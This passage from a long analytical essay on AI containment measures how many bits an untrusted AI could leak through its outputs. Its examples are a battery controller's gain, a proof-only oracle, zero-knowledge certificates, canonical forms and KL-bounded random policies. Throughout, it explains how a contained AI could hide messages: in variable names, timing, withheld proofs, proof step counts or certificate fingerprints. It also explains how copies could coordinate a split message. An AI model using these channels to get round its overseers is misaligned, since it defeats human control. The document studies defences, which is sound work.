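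The count also assumes that the AI submits only the gain, which the company inserts into its own program. If the AI writes the program, it can also choose how to word the code. A single eight-letter variable name can be spelled in 26^8 ways, which is about 37.6 bits, more than twice as many as the gain. Engineers can reduce these counts by measures such as allowing only one agreed form for equivalent programs.

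We can judge whether 15.8 bits is a lot by comparing it with thresholds that the US Department of Defense once published for covert channels in computers that hold classified data. They are in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short chapter of its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. The table compares these thresholds with the sentence about the alarm on rack seven, which has 98 characters, or 784 bits at 8 bits per character.

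| Guidance in the Orange Book | Rate of the channel | Time to send the rack-seven sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "High"; a system with classified data should not contain it | More than 100 bits per second | Less than 8 seconds |
| Acceptable in most applications | Less than 1 bit per second | More than 13 minutes |
| The system should be able to audit its use, wherever possible | More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | Less than 2 hours and 11 minutes |

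The Department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It tolerated slow channels because removing them often degrades the system for its legitimate users. The US government withdrew the Orange Book on 1 January 2000, along with the rest of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), and keeps the series available only for historical purposes.

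By this standard the gain hardly matters, because it is less than two typed characters, which a channel at the acceptable limit would carry in 16 seconds. But the thresholds were set for leaks of classified data, where the damage grows roughly with the amount leaked. An AI may need to send very little to influence a decision if people have already asked the question and are waiting for the answer.

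### Four hard cases

A unique correct answer can be dangerous to know. Suppose someone asks an AI for the two prime numbers whose product is a given 617-digit number, smaller one first. Only one pair is correct, and the checker can verify it by multiplying. The AI can only answer or refuse, so it has one bit of choice. But if a bank uses the 617-digit number to secure its website, anyone who reads the answer can impersonate the bank.

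*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The two primes are what Bostrom calls a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He also describes idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a competent person to fill in the details. Sometimes people only need to learn that something is possible. A company that announces a verified controller for some task reveals that one can be built, even if it never shows anyone the code.

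Smith's measure can't capture the harm from the two primes because his observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could have worked out the primes from the 617-digit number, so reading them adds no information. Real people can't do that, which is why they asked the AI. The same problem arises with many artifacts. Smith wrote that combining his approach with theories of how hard things are to compute would be valuable but challenging.

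Bostrom's definition also has gaps for present purposes. He deliberately left out false information, so the sentence about rack seven wouldn't count. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider came closer to what disclosure requires. They modelled how an observer's beliefs change on watching a program run, and allowed for an observer who starts with wrong assumptions. Applying this to the battery would require a model of what each operator believes, but the machine-only restriction was supposed to make modelling the reader unnecessary.

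An AI can have a great deal of choice over an artifact that teaches people nothing. A neural network with ten million 16-bit parameters offers 160 million bits of choice, and a check that only one in a thousand of the possible networks passed would remove only about ten of them. People learn nothing from the network as long as it stays sealed and they can't observe its effects, but that can change years later if an engineer opens the file after a fault. Sealing it may even attract readers, since Bostrom points out that people who notice an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. The bit count measures only how much the AI could choose, so it stays the same when someone opens the file and learns from it.

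One bit can also settle a major decision. An AI might search for a proof that a dam will withstand a coming flood. If it delivers a valid proof, residents of the town below stay, and if it doesn't, the authorities evacuate 50,000 people overnight. The AI can't fake a proof, but it can withhold one it has found, so its one-bit choice can determine whether the evacuation happens.

A leak of only a few bits can still be serious. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines a leak as the logarithm of a ratio, which is what an observer can expect to gain after seeing the output divided by what the observer could expect to gain before. A one-bit leak at most doubles the expected gain, but depending on the decision at stake, that could mean an increase from one pound to two or from a million pounds to two million.

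This limit is an average over the possible outcomes, too. A password checker with 65,536 possible passwords leaks one bit by Smith's measure. Nearly every guess fails and reveals almost nothing, but the rare correct guess reveals the entire password, raising the guesser's chance of knowing it from 1 in 65,536 to certainty. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) therefore uses two limits, one that covers all average-case leaks and a stricter one that also covers the worst single outcome. In the dam example, if the AI has delivered a proof before every flood for ten years, the first missing proof will alarm people much more than "one bit" suggests.

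Small leaks can add up at very different speeds over repeated questions. Smith compared the question "is the secret exactly this number?" with "is the secret at least this number?" Each leaks one bit. With 16 questions of the first kind, an observer can tell apart at most 17 cases, while 16 well-chosen questions of the second kind can identify any one of 65,536 secrets. A company that allows one bit per day therefore has to consider what the bits are about as well as how many there are.

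The hardest case for the restriction is probably a controller that people don't read but whose behaviour they can see, because this is the ordinary situation of a battery on a grid. If the operators never open the controller's file, they might see only the charge at the start and end of each two-hour step. They don't see the disturbance, which can be up to 5 percent of capacity either way. From a starting charge of 0.9, they can tell two gains apart with certainty only if the gains differ by more than 0.25. The acceptable interval is 1.75 wide, so at most seven gains are that far apart. Refusal is an eighth possible outcome, so a single step conveys at most 3 bits with certainty, instead of 15.8. Over weeks the disturbances partly average out, and the operators can estimate the gain more and more closely.

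A controller with more freedom can convey more information. In the version with a decision module, each order may aim for any charge between 0.15 and 0.85. If the main controller gives orders in whole percentage points, it has 71 options per step, or about 6.1 bits. Twelve steps a day give roughly 74 bits, and a year gives about 27,000, as much as 34 sentences the length of the one about rack seven. This rate is less than a hundredth of the rate at which the Orange Book asked for auditing. These figures are an upper limit on deliberate signalling, and the operators have no agreement with the AI about what any order means.

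The operators can learn from the battery by watching what it does. If it charges at four every morning and earns more than its neighbours, they will conclude that power is cheap at four, and other companies may copy the pattern. Bostrom notes that firms learn from rivals this way, by watching how they produce things and reverse-engineering their products. The operators would learn as much if the specification had allowed only that schedule and left the AI no choice.

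## Releasing only a verdict on a proof

The operators learn from the battery's controller because it leaves the AI's computer and they can watch what it does. A stricter rule would keep the artifact on that computer. The AI would write a proof, a machine would check it, and people would learn only whether it passed.

Versions of this idea date back to at least 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people confine advanced AI systems to a simulated world and let no information out until they know the systems are safe. He pointed out that a perfect seal would be pointless, because an AI has to affect people to be useful to them, and that even looking at the simulation lets information out. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracles, AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. They thought an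 oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after a standard set of axioms for mathematics, which gives about the shortest answer possible.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky presents the oracle in a conversation between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice offers to seal the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that the radio waves depend on the currents in the AI's chips. She cuts the answers to a few bits, and he raises the problem of timing. She then suggests asking the AI which of two policies would do more to get the world out of danger from AI. The answer takes one bit, but Bob sees no reason to trust it, since the AI could name whichever policy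 is more likely to lead to a hostile AI.

Alice's last offer doesn't ask anyone to trust the AI. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. People choose a theorem and state it formally before the AI starts work.
2. The AI's only output is an attempted proof, which goes straight to a verifier.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, without mistakes.
4. Thermite destroys the verifier, and the proof with it, before anyone can read the proof.
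5. Nothing else about the AI's work reaches people, including how long it took.

Bob agrees that this complete system might work. When Alice asked about policies, the AI could give either answer regardless of the facts. Here, if the theorem has no proof, the AI can only produce a 0. If a proof exists, the AI can supply or withhold it. So the AI has at most one bit of free choice, and it can't make a false theorem look proven as long as the axioms are sound.

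### What a verdict is worth

Bob then complains that the system is useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected to prime numbers, and he asks how that is going to save the world. He wants an AI that could protect people from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a while, and advancing mathematics in general doesn't do that. He thinks such a box would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own field, the mathematical theory of safe AI, only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems.

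That is plausible for a field still looking for its basic concepts, but it seems too pessimistic for engineering, where people often know exactly what they want to prove and can't find the proof. The battery engineers could write their own controller, with a gain of 0.5, and ask for a proof that the charge stays between 10 and 90 percent. That is easy enough to prove by hand, but a similar claim about a controller for a national grid might not be. If the verdict were 1, the engineers could run a controller that people designed, having received only the 1 from the AI.

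Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on *Provably Safe Systems*, makes a much stronger claim in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He says an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI with goals of its own could. He and Bob differ mainly over how often people can state their problem formally. For a power grid they often can, but nobody has a formal statement of "get the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI". Omohundro's design also releases the solution itself, so the AI can choose among all the solutions that would pass.

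People can sometimes recover a solution from verdicts alone. Suppose someone wants the smaller of the two prime factors of the 617-digit number that secures a bank's website. They can ask whether the number has a factor between 2 and some midpoint by submitting both that statement and its negation as theorems. The AI can prove only the true one. Each answer halves the range, so the questioner needs at most 1,025 questions to find the prime. If the questioner stops the first time the AI proves neither statement, the AI can choose only when that happens. This choice gives it about 10 bits of control over the output, while the questioner can learn a prime with about a hundred times as many bits. Verdicts can therefore be more useful than Bob allows, but this also means that destroying the proofs doesn't stop people from getting dangerous answers if they ask the right questions.

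### Who picks the theorem

Alice's final suggestion is that the AI could propose theorems as well as prove them. It might outline a "tiling agent", a theoretical design for an agent that can build successors like itself. This worries Bob a great deal because he expects such an outline to give the AI a rich output channel and many ways to influence future AI designs, perhaps through an unnoticed flaw in decision theory. The proof guarantees only that the proposed theorem follows from the axioms. The AI still chooses which of countless theorems to propose, and a 1,000-character statement is ten times as long as the sentence about the alarm on rack seven.

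Bob doesn't consider a compromise in which people write a list of theorems and the AI picks one to prove. If the list has 1,023 theorems, all provable, and the AI may also prove none, it has 1,024 options, or 10 bits of choice. That is much less than if it could choose any theorem, but ten times as much as with a single theorem.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the engineers draft 1,000 controllers, request a verdict on each, and install the first one that passes. If 300 of the designs are provably safe, the AI can determine which of them is installed by withholding proofs of the earlier ones, or it can withhold all 300 proofs so that none is installed. That gives it a choice of 301 outcomes, or about 8.2 bits, even though people designed every controller and chose every theorem. If the engineers wait for all the verdicts before deciding, the AI can send up to 300 bits, one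 for each provable design.

A theorem can also fail to mean what its author intended. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates logical conditions into formulas that equal zero exactly when the condition holds. The condition that p times q equals N becomes

(pq − N)² = 0

Adding the formulas for two conditions requires both to hold, because a sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if every term is zero. Multiplying them requires at least one to hold. Somebody might use the formula above to ask whether N has proper factors, but p = 1 and q = N satisfy it for every N, so the verdict is always 1 and carries no information. As Gabbay notes, a certificate for a specification doesn't show that the specification is the right one. A single bit also gives people very little to alert them to such a mistake, whereas a proof containing "p = 1"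 would have revealed it immediately.

### Refusals and delays

A verdict of 1 has a definite meaning, but a 0 could mean that the theorem is false, that the axioms can't settle it, that the proof is too hard for the AI, or that the AI has a proof and is withholding it.

How much a 0 changes people's minds depends on how reliable they think the AI is. Suppose half the theorems the engineers ask about are provable, and the AI normally proves nine in ten of those. Out of 200 theorems, 100 are provable and the AI proves 90. The other 110 get a 0, and only 10 of them are provable. An engineer who sees a 0 should lower the chance that the theorem is provable from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The engineer would lower it just as much if the AI had found a proof and secretly withheld it.

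The engineers could decide beforehand to treat a 0 as if they had never asked. This works when there is an acceptable default, as with the battery, whose backup controller keeps running. It is harder for the dam, where neither default is easy to accept. If the authorities would have evacuated the town anyway, the 0 changes nothing, but if they would have let people stay, the missing proof may frighten them into ordering an evacuation.

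Delays are easier to deal with. If people could see the minute a verdict arrived, it would carry about 10.5 bits instead of one. The midnight rule for the battery's controller works here too, as long as the company releases every verdict at the fixed hour, whether or not the AI has finished. The AI's electricity use could also leak information, as could its internal activity if researchers study it while it works, so the company needs to guard the computer room as carefully as the output cable.

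### Checking a proof that nobody reads

For most purposes, mathematicians need to know only that a proof exists, so they lose little if the proof itself is destroyed. The programming language Lean builds this into its logic. Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a program has the right type. Under a rule called proof irrelevance, Lean treats any two proofs of the same theorem as equal, so later theorems can use the result whichever proof the AI found.

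With ordinary programs, users need more than a verdict on the proof. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, passed its test suite and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, as long as the file is within a set size limit. A company that wants this library could discard the proof, but it has to keep the program, which the AI wrote. The theorem would also hold for a program that returns the file without compressing it, so the AI has a great deal of choice in what it writes. Releasing only a verdict removes that choice only when people have already written the program themselves.

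The verifier also has to be free of exploitable bugs. If it accepts a bogus proof, the AI can produce a 1 for a false theorem, and the verdict loses its main advantage over the AI's opinion. Lean has several independent checkers, including one in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself, and anyone can build another. A company could require all of them to accept a proof, so that a bug in one wouldn't be enough to let a false theorem through. But once the thermite has destroyed the proof, nobody can recheck it when a new bug turns up, and the company would have to ask the AI again.

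Cryptography offers a way to keep some evidence without keeping a readable proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a computation gave a certain result while hiding a secret input. Here the computation is the proof check and the secret is the proof. For a public theorem T, the claim is

there is a p such that typecheck(T, p) = true

and readers of the certificate learn that such a p exists but not what it is. Prunescu (2025), in *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting*, traces the idea of protecting mathematical proofs this way to Blum. For Lean, Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University built a system called zkPi, and SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner* reports that it won the US National Security Agency's annual prize.

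zkPi handles only part of Lean's logic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tried two other routes. For microLean they wrote a small checker for a much simplified language. For macroLean they ran an existing checker for full Lean inside a zkVM, a simulated computer that produces a certificate that it ran a given program correctly. They could switch the hiding of the proof on or off. The table gives the range over three elementary theorems, one of them that n + m equals m + n.

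| Method | Time to make the certificate | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lean, proof readable | None needed | 1.2 to 2.6 milliseconds | 3 to 61 KB |
| microLean | 3.4 to 67 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 seconds | 3.1 to 3.5 MB |
| macroLean, hiding off | 12 to 120 seconds | 0.06 to 0.15 seconds | 2.7 to 5.6 MB |
| macroLean, hiding on | 15 to 19 minutes | About 0.3 seconds | About 4 KB |

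Certifying a proof that n + m = m + n took a quarter of an hour, which is a long time for such a simple theorem. Most of that time goes to a final step of fixed size, which shouldn't take longer for longer proofs, although the earlier steps do. microLean was faster but ran out of memory on the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. These are early results on tiny theorems, so they aren't a reliable guide to how much time or memory certifying a grid controller would take.

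A bug in the checker inside a certificate can also let someone make a valid certificate for a false claim. Wang and colleagues describe how Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it knew a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to make a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm that the firm didn't have.

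A more basic problem is that the oracle has to protect the reader from the prover, and zero-knowledge proofs are designed to protect the prover's secret. An AI that made its own 4 KB certificate might be able to control some of its roughly 32,000 bits. Even if the company's machine makes the certificate, macroLean publishes a fingerprint of the input file and the number of definitions and theorems in it, both of which depend on the AI's proof. The AI could probably send 10 bits by splitting the proof into more or fewer steps to choose among 1,024 different counts. It could also choose 20 bits of the fingerprint by trying about a million variants of the proof. A company that only wants a verdict for itself does better to run the ordinary checker, which takes milliseconds, and delete the proof. If outsiders need convincing, a machine they trust should read the certificate and pass on only the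 0 or 1.

### A budget of N bits

Even a perfect one-bit oracle sends more than one bit if people use it more than once. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses the critique that a very intelligent AI could smuggle dangerous effects into verified solutions by steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking data. Commenters on the post again raise the critics' question of how anyone could model the reader.

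One commenter offered an answer. Assume that people are psychologically safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. On this commenter's reading, the post sketches a specification under which each use of the AI conveys at most one bit. If people may use the AI no more than N times (strictly, N − 1), they stay within the limit. With b bits per use and n uses, the condition is

n × b < N

This is about the simplest possible model of the reader, and unlike the others it doesn't need to predict how a sentence affects a person. If N were 100, the engineers could ask for 99 clean verdicts. If they let the arrival time leak information, each verdict would use about 10.5 bits and they would have to stop after nine.

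Nobody knows a good value for N. The commenter suggests using the first few bits to find higher safe values, but that means taking the AI's advice about how much of its advice is safe. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough upper limit. In a fourteen-minute chat at the throttled pace, the AI writes fewer than 500 words, or about 22,000 bits of text, and chats at that pace moved people's opinions as much as the best human debaters did. So N has to be well below 22,000 if "safe" means that opinions hardly move. The experiments don't show what 100 bits would do.

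The dam is a harder problem, because there a single bit causes 50,000 people to move. No value of N above 1 rules that out, and with N = 1 nobody could use the AI. The assumption makes more sense as protection against manipulation, where an AI needs many words to mislead somebody, but it offers no protection when people have arranged in advance to act on the answer.

The commenter thinks that 1,000 hostile bits in one minute are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, and so proposes different limits for different periods. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured gives some support to letting the budget refill. But written records don't fade, and a company that logs every verdict can read the whole year's allowance in an afternoon.

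Drugs and diseases also change how people think, so no one can rely on a limit that counts only messages until there are separate proofs about the physical surroundings.

The last difficulty is that there may be several AIs. If ten systems each have a budget of 100 bits, together they can send 1,000. The commenter would allow each system its own N only if someone could prove that the systems can't coordinate, even without communicating. Copies of one model might coordinate this way fairly easily. If each copy knows its own serial number, the third can send the third part of a message and trust the others to send theirs, because they all reason the same way. Bob raises a similar worry about future AIs when Alice proposes asking about the two policies. Cutting the cables between the copies doesn't rule out such coordination, so without a proof, the cautious course is to give all the systems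 one shared budget.

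## Removing the AI's choice among correct answers

The company can destroy a proof once a machine has checked it, but it has to keep the battery's controller so that it can run. The AI chose the controller's gain from 57,345 that would all have passed, and people will see how the controller behaves. The company can still reduce the number of gains the AI can choose from.

David Dalrymple described a sequence of ways to do this in a comment under *proveably safe self driving cars*, a LessWrong post proposing that simple, provably safe code should restrict what an AI driver may do. One reader objected that an AI could hide messages in the outputs that the code allows. The poster replied that a hidden message is useful only if somebody outside can detect it, in which case the code should be able to detect it too. That doesn't work for the battery, because an acceptable gain looks the same whether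 or not it carries a message. Dalrymple's methods reduce the number of different things the AI could have submitted, rather than trying to spot messages.

### One correct answer

Dalrymple starts with tasks where the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, which leaves the AI no way to hide a message in its choice of answer.

The battery's specification accepts a whole interval of gains, so the engineers would have to ask for more. Suppose they want the gain with the smallest worst-case deviation from half charge. By the earlier calculation, that deviation is

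0.4|1 − k| + 0.05

The first term is zero only when k = 1, so 1 is the only correct answer, and the proof of uniqueness takes one line. The AI can only submit 1 or refuse, so it has one bit of choice.

Unfortunately, the only controller that meets this specification is the backup controller described earlier, which earns so little that the engineers don't want it. They could instead ask for the safe controller that earns the most, but then they would have to describe prices, wear and demand precisely enough for one controller to earn more than all the others.

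Even then, some schedules may tie. Suppose the battery has to take in 60 MWh between two and four in the morning, and power costs the same in both hours. In whole megawatt-hours, there are 61 equally cheap ways to split the charging. The company could decide beforehand to accept only the schedule that charges the most in the first hour, which here means all 60 MWh.

This is a small linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are simple weighted sums. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) showed that, for any linear program, a machine can check with little computation that an answer follows a tie-breaking rule of this kind. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any solution to the dual limits how good a solution to the original can be. If the AI supplies a schedule and a dual solution with the same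 value, no schedule can be better. To break ties, the method changes the problem very slightly, much as if power in the first hour were a tiny fraction of a penny cheaper, so that only the preferred schedule is best.

For a problem with d variables and constraints, the check takes about d² steps, while the fastest known way to solve the problem takes about d^2.37. With 10,000 variables, solving would take about 30 times as long as checking, ignoring constant factors. Goemans and colleagues had a similar worry that a central authority publishing shared cryptographic parameters might pick ones with a weakness that only it knows about. If the authority has to prove that its parameters are the canonical ones, people know that it "had no choice".

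### Different files that do the same thing

Many solutions differ only in ways that don't matter. If the AI lists ten batteries that should charge tonight, it can put them in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, which gives it 21.8 bits of choice. A machine can remove that choice by sorting the list by serial number. The sorted list is a canonical form, one agreed representative for all the artifacts that count as equivalent.

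Controllers also have canonical forms. The AI might write

u = −0.5(x − 0.5)

or

u = 0.25 − 0.5x

which are the same controller. A machine can multiply out every such formula into the second form. It can also delete comments and rename the variables a, b, c in order of appearance, which removes the 37.6 bits that the AI could otherwise put into an eight-letter name. The machine does this after the AI has submitted its work, so the AI doesn't have to cooperate.

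Converting equivalent answers to a single form works well for simple formulas. For ordinary programs, no algorithm can always decide whether two of them do the same thing, so any conversion that preserves what programs do will leave some equivalent programs in different forms.

Removing the AI's choice is harder with neural networks. The neurons within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, so a machine can sort them into a fixed order. If the earlier network, with 160 million bits of choice, has ten layers of 1,000 neurons, sorting removes about 8,500 bits per layer. The total is 85,000 bits, or about 0.05% of the choice.

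### A box that only answers questions

If the conversion is too hard, Dalrymple would keep the solution inside the box and only let people query it, with requests such as "next action please". The user must prove that any two equivalent solutions would give the same answer to the query. A user could ask how much the battery should charge now, but not how long the program is, because two programs can do the same job and have different lengths.

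This method suits a battery controller, which needs to be asked only one question, "next action please", every two hours. The company could write the question itself and prove once that it is harmless. The box would have to return each answer after a fixed delay, because equivalent programs can take different amounts of time to run. But the method hides only differences that don't affect behaviour. Gains of 0.2 and 1.8 lead to different answers, so the AI can still choose between them.

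### Counting the behaviours that remain

Dalrymple notes that most real problems have many equally acceptable strategies that behave differently. His next step is to group these strategies by behaviour and prove an upper bound on the number of groups, which limits what the AI can send.

An upper bound on the number of groups is enough. The easiest way to get one is probably to make the slot smaller. If the company's program has room for only a three-bit setting, the AI can choose among at most eight outcomes, however many good controllers exist.

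For the battery, the company can round every gain to a multiple of 0.25. Seven of these multiples, 0.25 through 1.75, are acceptable, and refusal is the eighth possible outcome. The machine should check the gain after rounding it. A gain of 0.125 is acceptable, but it lies halfway between 0 and 0.25, and if the machine rounds it down to 0, the controller never corrects anything.

| What the company accepts | Outcomes, including refusal | Free choice |
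|---|---|---|
| Any acceptable 16-bit gain | 57,346 | 15.8 bits |
| Multiples of 0.25 | 8 | 3 bits |
| Multiples of 0.5 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Only the gain with the smallest worst-case deviation | 2 | 1 bit |

Dalrymple suggested that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay" for everything the AI could send to humans, insecure computer systems or machines that make biological sequences. If the company allows only the gains 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and accepts one submission a day, it meets this limit exactly. Over a year that is 730 bits, slightly less than the 784 bits in the sentence about the alarm on rack seven. The version of the controller that gives a fresh order at every step had about 74 bits a day, which makes the limit much harder to meet. To meet it, the AI would have to pick one of three ready-made schedules each morning.

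He gave no derivation for the 2-bit figure, and the decisions people base on the AI's output matter at least as much as the number of bits. The drawback of a small slot is easier to see, since the company has to use a gain of 0.5 or 1 even if the best gain is 0.7.

### Letting chance choose

Often so many behaviours remain that no useful bound is possible. In that case, Dalrymple proposes leaving most of the choice to chance. The AI submits a policy that gives each correct behaviour a probability, and a separate source of randomness draws one of them. The gatekeeper limits how far the policy may depart from a neutral reference distribution. He suggests using a kind of average over all correct behaviours as the reference.

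He measures the departure by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here Q(x) is the probability of behaviour x under the reference, P(x) is its probability under the AI's policy, and the sum runs over all behaviours. Suppose the reference gives each of the seven rounded gains a probability of one in seven. If the AI's policy does the same, the divergence is 0. If the AI picks 1.75 half the time and the other six equally often the rest of the time, the divergence is about 0.5 bits. If it always picks 1.75, the divergence is log2 7, or 2.8 bits.

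Dalrymple would train policies that stay close to the reference by using entropy regularization, which rewards a system for keeping its choices spread out. He thinks GFlowNets (generative flow networks) can do this elegantly. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. If every acceptable controller scores 1 and every other controller scores 0, a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces all the acceptable ones equally often.

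The mathematics behind this is fairly well developed. *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (2023) proves that one type of GFlowNet reaches the highest entropy possible for a GFlowNet. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) extends an earlier proof that GFlowNets are equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, so that it also covers processes that can return to an earlier state. But a theorem about ideal training doesn't certify a network that an untrusted AI has trained. Somebody would still have to measure how strongly that network favors some correct answers over others.

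If every policy the AI might submit has a divergence of at most ε bits from the same reference, then one observed behaviour reveals at most ε bits on average about which policy the AI chose. This is a standard result in information theory, and it holds whatever code the AI and the observer have agreed on. The bounds for separate submissions add up, so a hundred submissions reveal at most 100ε bits on average. If the AI can still refuse, its choice of whether to do so can reveal information beyond this bound.

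Because the divergence is an average, a policy can stay within the limit and still make one behaviour far more likely than it is under the reference. If the reference again gives all 57,345 acceptable gains equal probability and the limit is one bit, the AI could submit a policy that picks one particular gain 9 percent of the time and otherwise draws at random. This policy passes with a divergence of 0.99 bits, although it produces that gain more than 5,000 times as often as the reference does. Engineers who can't accept this could instead limit the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x). If no behaviour may be more than twice as likely as under the reference, the leak is also at most one bit by Smith's stricter measure.

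The source of the random draws also has to make each draw after the AI has submitted its table, and then keep the draw secret. If a table assigns a different gain to each of seven equally likely draws, every gain has a probability of one in seven and the divergence is 0. But if the AI knows in advance that tonight's draw will be 3, it can choose tonight's gain by putting it in row 3. And if an observer learns the draw, the battery's behaviour shows them what the AI put in that row.

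A bound on the divergence also doesn't ensure that the reference is good. Three of the seven gains are above 1, so with no disturbance they make the battery overshoot half charge at every step, which wears out the cells. A company that chooses a gain at random will often get one of these. If the specification leaves out a requirement, a random choice will sometimes violate it.

### How small the leak can get

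Dalrymple said that he had not worked out all the details. In another comment in the same thread under *proveably safe self driving cars*, the writer predicts that the overhead will grow without limit as the permitted leak approaches zero, with a multiplier like log(1/ε), where ε is the leak that the engineers will accept. The writer suggests that in practice the leak might be something like a bit per sentence, so 1,000 sentences would leak 1,000 bits. The realistic guarantee might therefore be no tighter than "not 1GB".

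A guarantee that an AI can leak at most one gigabyte (8 billion bits) could stop it from smuggling out a very large file, such as a copy of itself, but would still allow ten million sentences like the one about rack seven.

The formula in the comment doesn't really support such a pessimistic conclusion. With base-2 logarithms, limiting the leak to a thousandth of a bit multiplies the work by about 10, and limiting it to a millionth multiplies the work by about 20. At a thousandth of a bit per sentence, 1,000 sentences would leak one bit in total. If the work really grows this slowly, tight limits are practical.

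A better reason for pessimism is that engineers may have to estimate the leak by running the policy many times, since Dalrymple allows a statistical estimate where a proof isn't feasible. To be 95 percent sure that some behaviour occurs less than once in a million runs, they need about three million runs without seeing it. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, not its logarithm. Nobody in the thread offers a proof or an experiment, so "not 1GB" is one person's guess about an unbuilt system.

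### Ammann's one bit

Nora Ammann relies on the strictest method, requiring a unique solution, in her reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI. She argues that if the gatekeeper verifies that a solution is correct and unique, the contained AI can only give that answer or decline, so its causal power is at most one bit. Where verifying uniqueness is too hard, she would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice.

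*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies a nearly identical situation, in which a powerful but untrusted prover helps a weaker verifier with a problem that has many solutions. In a pseudo-deterministic proof, whatever the prover does, the verifier ends up with either one canonical solution or none. The definition requires this only with a probability of at least two thirds, but repeated runs can make failure very unlikely. Uniqueness therefore does limit the prover to one bit of choice, whether the verifier gets the solution or nothing, and the argument depends on whether its premises hold.

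People have to write the specification without the AI. For the battery, "smallest worst-case deviation" gives k = 1, while "smallest acceptable gain" gives k = 0.125. Both have a unique answer, so an AI that drafts the requirement can choose the controller through the wording. It then regains the kind of freedom an oracle has when it picks its own theorem, even though every answer comes with a valid proof of uniqueness. People also have to set the tie-breaking rule without the AI, and a careless rule can do harm even when no AI is involved. For example, a gain of 0.125 has no safety margin, so the battery can leave its safe range if the disturbance is 0.06 instead of the assumed 0.05.

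The answer also has to be the only thing that gets out, so the company still has to release it at a fixed hour to keep the timing from carrying information. The certificate can also leak information. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their definition makes the solution unique but still allows the prover many successful strategies, so an AI with only one controller to offer may have many ways of proving that it is the right one. The company should delete the certificate after checking it, as it would the oracle's proofs.

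The hardest premise to meet is that somebody can prove uniqueness. The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to do without such a proof in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), which imagines a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter that lets out only a yes or a no. The owner asks whether the genie can find a proof of length 1, then asks a new genie about length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, and continues like this, with about two questions for each bit of the proof. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies could find.

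As with the provability oracle, the genies can't fake a yes, but the scheme has no check on whether a no is true. If a genie withholds a proof that begins with 0, the search moves on to proofs that begin with 1, so by withholding at the right moments the genies can steer it to almost any proof they like. The owner was supposed to prevent this by threatening to destroy any genie that answered no. Readers objected that genies might sacrifice themselves for one another, and Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

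A uniqueness proof makes threats unnecessary because it proves every "no" answer correct. Goemans and colleagues suggest that such proofs are available, in general, for problems where a machine can efficiently check both that a solution exists and that none exists. Linear programming is one example. They found several others, such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, checking takes about n^1.5 steps, while the usual search takes n².

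For many practical problems, though, proving that something doesn't exist is much harder. Deciding how much each battery should charge can be a linear program, but choosing which power stations to switch on involves yes-or-no decisions, and such problems are in general at least as hard as NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. To show that a plan is first in some order, the AI has to rule out every earlier plan. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if any NP-complete problem had a pseudo-deterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds of questions and answers, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists think doesn't happen.

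That result concerns methods that work on every case of a problem, so an AI might still prove uniqueness for one grid. Proofs with many more rounds exist, but they need an extraordinarily powerful prover. Ammann's one bit is therefore a reasonable target for some well-structured problems, but counting on it for problems full of yes-or-no decisions would be unwise.

### What cryptographers do about untrusted programs

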